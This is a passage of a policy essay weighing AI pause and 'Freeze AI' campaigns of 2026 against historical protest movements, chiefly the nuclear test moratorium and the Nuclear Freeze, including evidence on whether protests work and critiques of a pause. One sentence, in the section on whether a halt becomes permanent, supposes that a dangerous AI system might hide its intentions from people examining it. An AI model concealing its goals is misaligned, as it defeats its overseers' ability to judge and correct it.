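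There is better evidence on whether protests work in general. Researchers compare places where it rained on the day of a national protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps some people at home but has nothing to do with their politics, so a later difference between the rainy and dry places is probably an effect of the protest. One such study examined the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009 and found that the Republican vote share in a later election was about 1.5 percentage points lower where it had rained.

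A donor to PauseAI US reviewed five studies, most of which used rainfall to estimate the effects of protests, and was 90 percent confident that protests work in some settings. The peaceful protests appeared to help their causes, while violent protests in the 1960s appeared to backfire. But all five studies concerned large, nationwide US protests on issues that many people already cared about. They measured votes and opinions, which could lead to an international treaty only indirectly. The reviewer also found that the evidence for peaceful protests would be considerably weaker if a few studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

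In her reply, Elmore said that the studies would not have swayed her if they had found little effect, or a huge one. She doubts that researchers can control for enough variables with so few historical examples, and she trusts her own understanding of social change more than the studies. She also values protests for showing commitment and building a community, which the studies did not measure. Her doubts about the research are reasonable, but they apply at least as much to her own examples, such as women's suffrage, where nobody has controlled for other variables.

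### Objections to the comparison

People could picture what a nuclear bomb does because they had seen Hiroshima, and they later worried about fallout in their children's milk. Harrison accepts that AI has had no comparable "warning shot", but offers genetically modified crops as a counterexample. In the late 1990s, European protesters helped bring about a halt to new approvals, although no disaster had occurred. Campaigners spoke more about injustice than risk, and they benefited from public alarm over mad cow disease, which was unrelated to the crops. But farmers in the United States kept planting because the halt applied only in Europe, and an AI pause with the same limit would be of little use to PauseAI.

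Nuclear weapons did not always feel like a vivid danger either. Meyer finds it "astonishingly easy to forget about nuclear weapons", and most people have forgotten about them for most of the nuclear age. Protest grew when something reminded people of the danger, such as fallout or officials who talked about winning a nuclear war. AI protest may be following the same pattern, since PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged in September 2026 after alarming news.

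A harder objection, raised in a reply to Harrison, is that none of his movements had faced companies that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison answered that what companies could spend is different from what they do spend, and that other industries also had a lot to lose. A 2010 German law extending the lives of nuclear power plants was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, and the government reversed the extension the next year after the Fukushima accident and mass protests. The MX campaign also beat better-funded opponents, including the Pentagon and its contractors. But the Fukushima accident helped the German protesters, and the MX campaign benefited from opposing a missile plan that threatened to take over a large part of two states.

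AI companies have also grown enormously since Harrison wrote, when he valued OpenAI at around $30 billion. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. It can hardly compete on money, so it needs many volunteers or an event that makes the industry's case hard to defend.

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think its protests could do harm. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that persuasion works best the first time someone hears an argument. If people first meet the idea of AI catastrophe through a handful of protesters who look like cranks, they may dismiss it and be harder to persuade later. He would raise public awareness first and protest afterwards. Elmore replied that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that no evidence supports the fear of a backlash.

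Others in the discussion pointed to large protests that did not follow a long series of small ones, such as the campaign against a new railway station in Stuttgart. But the Stuttgart protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in the region, and the Freeze had similar help from existing peace groups and churches. This supports a weaker version of Elmore's claim, that a large protest needs existing organizers, though they need not have spent years beforehand holding small protests.

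Meyer's account suggests that small protests are more likely to be ignored than to provoke a backlash. In August 2023, on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary, activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Photographs show a couple of dozen people, and the march got little attention even though the film *Oppenheimer* had just come out.

### From 300 marchers to a million

The London march in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organized it with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 would take about seven years, or 12 doublings, to reach a million, the size of the 1982 march in New York.

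Even this may be optimistic, because the trend rests on a few protests and PauseAI UK itself calls it very rough. About half of the people at the February march came through Pull the Plug, so some of the growth came from working with another group. In early 2025, Elmore said that attendance at her group's San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40, although protests had spread to more cities.

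PauseAI UK does not expect to get there by steady growth alone. In one of its scenarios, an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. Movements can grow faster than PauseAI has. The Freeze went from a four-page proposal to the New York march in about two years. But even a march of that size did not win a freeze. In February 2003, more than 10 million people around the world protested against the coming invasion of Iraq, which went ahead the next month. Cortright believes the antiwar movement eventually helped to get American troops out, but that was eight years later, in 2011, and PauseAI does not think it has that long.

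PauseAI UK's other scenario needs far fewer people. It would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with about 20 in each constituency ready to email their member of Parliament and attend meetings together. Growing from 300 to 10,000 would take five doublings, or about three years, although a volunteer has to do much more than someone who comes to a march. This kind of lobbying is close to what Meindertsma says PauseAI already does. It also resembles the campaign against the MX missile, in which activists lobbied their own representatives and Congress cut the program to a quarter of its planned size.

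## The test moratorium and the Nuclear Freeze as models for the demand

Volunteers who lobby politicians need something definite to ask for. Pause advocates can find two examples of a simple halt in nuclear history. In the test moratorium of 1958, three governments stopped testing without signing an agreement. The Nuclear Freeze would have been a binding agreement between the superpowers, but they never agreed to it.

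### Whether a temporary halt becomes permanent

In 2023 one critic of a long AI pause cited the nuclear test moratorium as a warning. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the 1974 halt to research that combined DNA from different organisms, but others become lasting bans. The critic included nuclear testing among the lasting bans because the 1963 treaty supposedly turned the 1958 moratorium into law. The critic estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of a similar outcome for AI, in which open-ended legal restrictions delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

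Part of the reasoning is that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, since a dangerous system might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. If a pause lasted until companies supplied a proof, it could go on for decades. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so the first companies to resume training could make a sudden leap. A longer pause would mean a bigger leap, which governments would be more reluctant to allow. A short halt can also become permanent, as it did in Germany, where the government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed every plant.

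Nuclear testing is a poor example of a pause becoming permanent, though. The moratorium covered underground tests and collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty left those tests legal. The aftermath better supports the critic's other worry, since the weapons laboratories had designs waiting, which helps to explain the rush of tests in 1962. An AI pause that rested on declarations alone could end the same way, with companies rushing to train the models they had put off.

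The American moratorium of 1992 suits the argument better. Congress stopped nuclear testing for nine months, and the United States then went more than 30 years without another nuclear explosion. But the Cold War had ended, and the government had less use for new warheads. Halts seem to last when few powerful people want the activity to resume, as with human cloning, another of the critic's examples. Because demand for stronger AI systems is so high, a pause is probably more likely to break down early than to last too long.

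The critic also thought that a long pause would be hard to enforce. The price of computation has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, prices could return to their original level within a decade. The critic concluded that a pause of more than a few decades might need a global police state. The two fears, that a pause would last forever and that it would fall apart, could both come true if law-abiding countries kept their bans while others went ahead.

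PauseAI's demand for a halt of no fixed length raises the first worry, and other campaigns have not settled how long a pause should last either. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, asks for a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. Further down, it asks for one until a global treaty is drafted, which could come much sooner. Irreplaceable links to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development, so people would at least know which part to expect to end. A fixed end date would be clearer still, but every rival would then also know when to have its next training run ready.

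### What the 1963 treaty allowed

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which was what frightened parents most wanted. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. New Kontinent's *We need a new peace movement to prevent nuclear war* credits the anti-nuclear movement with giving the Kennedy administration a reason to negotiate, and says the treaty restrained testing without ending the arms race.

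The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty limited where countries tested much more than how often. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after 1963. American laboratories used underground tests to develop warheads for a new kind of missile that could strike several targets at once.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a law that stopped companies from releasing their most powerful models but let them keep training and using them internally. PauseAI avoids this by calling for a pause on training. Under WeMove Europe's petition, companies would also have to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building them.

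### Lovely's lessons from the Freeze

Lovely sees the Freeze as a ready-made model for stopping what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the AI companies' race to replace people with machines. He stresses that the demand was easy to understand and, citing Henry Maar's history of the movement, argues that it opened up a debate long dominated by men with technical degrees. Forsberg thought that "technical and quantitative arguments" put most people off, and PauseAI's 2024 proposal was full of them, with figures such as a trillion parameters and 10^25 operations. But her own demand was simple partly because people know roughly what it means to stop building missiles, whereas "Freeze AI" could mean an end to training, to new products or to new data centers.

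Lovely also admires the campaign's bipartisan reach. According to the Christian magazine Sojourners, Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced legislation in 1979 to freeze nuclear weapons levels, before Forsberg had published her proposal. When the first ballot question passed in western Massachusetts, Kehler took the result as a sign that Americans were receptive to such ideas, according to The Nation's *We must continue fighting for the impossible*.

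The same voters had just backed Reagan, however, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported a freeze. People can favor a freeze without caring enough about it to change their vote. Humans in Control, an American group founded in January 2026, hopes to avoid that problem by starting with the primaries. In states that will probably vote early in 2028, it is recruiting volunteers to press candidates of both parties before the candidates settle their positions. The group says that grassroots pressure alone will not produce the international agreement it wants.

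Churches gave the Freeze existing local organizations and moral authority. Sojourners says religious activists helped create the campaign, and credits the wider movement with starting negotiations that cut nuclear arsenals by more than 80 percent. The arsenals did shrink by about that much, but mostly after the Cold War ended, when both governments had other reasons to cut them.

### The "Freeze AI" campaigns of 2026

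Irreplaceable has done the most to apply the word "freeze" to AI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It wants to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and get Congress to regulate the technology. To promote its walkout on October 20, the group told supporters that experts had called a nuclear freeze naive, but a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account omits the year after the rally, when new American missiles arrived in Europe and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

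The slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't specify what would stop or for how long. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a national freeze with more public oversight. KQED described it as a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set rules. Neither version would require China to stop, whereas Forsberg considered it essential that the Soviet Union stop too.

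Some of the walkout's partners have more specific aims. Humans in Control wants a verifiable agreement that no company or country will develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded another partner, Evitable, wants to stop AI by targeting chips. A short slogan lets these groups march together, but legislators will eventually ask them what a bill should contain.

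The number of partners listed on Irreplaceable's website grew from 18 to 22. They include National Nurses United, Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Most of the well-known partners are progressive and none is a church, so the coalition is much narrower than the one Lovely admires. The Freeze also began on the left, but it won over bishops and retired admirals in only about two years. Irreplaceable's closest equivalent to the admirals is people inside the AI companies. It quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says companies must improve their models more slowly.

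Activists held rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, KQED reported. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at a state college north of New York City. The crowds were small for a campaign that compares itself with the 1982 march, though the group was only about two months old.

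Ballots may be a better guide to how many people agree. In November 2026 voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says voters really want a pause on AI itself. That may be true of some, but a pause was not on the ballot. One of the signs outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a person can hold that view without wanting to stop AI research. The Freeze referendums gave clearer evidence because people voted on the freeze itself.

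PauseAI is not on either version of Irreplaceable's partner list. In PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and Fournes present "a pause" as the answer to catastrophic risk and want to build a constituency around that risk. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. Irreplaceable has a wider range of complaints, including lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate. PauseAI may also be wary of looking hostile to AI in general. In a reply to Transformer's guide to the protest groups, it objected to the label "anti-AI".

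At the end of November, Semafor reported on another new campaign to freeze AI development. Rothman (2026) wrote about it the next day in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review. He said, as a criticism, that the most dogmatic opponents of AI had now settled on the Freeze as their historical model.

### The case against the Freeze

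Rothman repeats the judgment of the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer defended nuclear deterrence, the theory that neither side will attack if the other can always strike back. Under this theory, peace depends on whether enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. Stopping production does nothing to ensure that and could make matters worse by preventing a country from replacing missiles that had become easy to destroy.

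Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In March 1983 he told a convention of evangelical Christians that it would reward the Soviet Union for its military buildup and leave aging American forces vulnerable. He had a point about Europe, where the Soviet Union had already deployed a new generation of medium-range missiles and the American ones had not yet arrived.

The Freeze's supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union was ahead in large land-based missiles, and the United States was ahead in bombers and submarine warheads. Either country could destroy the other many times over, so a lead in one category mattered little. Forsberg answered the argument about vulnerability by warning that the next generation of missiles would be better at destroying the other side's weapons, which would tempt both governments to fire first in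 a crisis. A freeze would have kept both countries from building them. This reply was strong on long-range weapons but weaker on Europe.

The Freeze never won a binding halt, so critics who point this out are harder to answer. Lisnoff, who hosted a picnic for the campaign at his home, concludes that "not much has changed since the Freeze". Politics Outdoors (2026), a blog by a scholar who wrote a dissertation on the movement, gives a more favorable assessment. It argues that the result was "both less and more" than most activists had imagined and, like Meyer, links the arms agreements to the end of the Cold War.

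That defense may not reassure PauseAI much. Eliminating one class of missiles made the world somewhat safer even though the others remained. But if training a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that restricted some AI systems and let the most dangerous training continue would achieve much less.

### How the arguments apply to the United States and China

A freeze on AI would lock in an American advantage, since American companies have the most capable models. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to raise Reagan's objection that a freeze preserves the other side's lead. The old reply that the two sides are roughly equal would not help much either. A country with fewer warheads can still deter an attack, but a lead of a few months in AI could decide who builds superintelligence first if the agreement collapsed.

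Krauthammer's charge of emptiness is weaker against an AI pause than it was against the Freeze. The Freeze would have left about 50,000 nuclear weapons in place, and deterrence offered a reason to think neither side would use them. Pause advocates want to stop before anyone has built a superintelligence, and building a second one would not make the first easier to control. This reply assumes that superintelligence would be very dangerous, and the Washington Free Beacon argues that the AI safety movement's proposals could not meaningfully reduce the risks anyway.

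The complaint about aging weapons has a closer parallel in AI. Existing systems have faults, and a ban on training their successors could keep companies from replacing them with safer ones. PauseAI would still allow smaller models, and researchers could keep studying and correcting the systems already in use. It is unclear whether that would be enough, particularly if the safest designs need large training runs.

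Forsberg's supporters also said that a complete halt would be easier to check than numerical limits, because any new missile would be a violation. A pause on AI would only partly share this advantage, because finding the chips does not reveal what they are being used for.

Unlike Forsberg's proposal and PauseAI's treaty, the "national freeze" that the Boston students called for is open to the charge of unilateral disarmament, which American politicians who worry about China will probably raise first.
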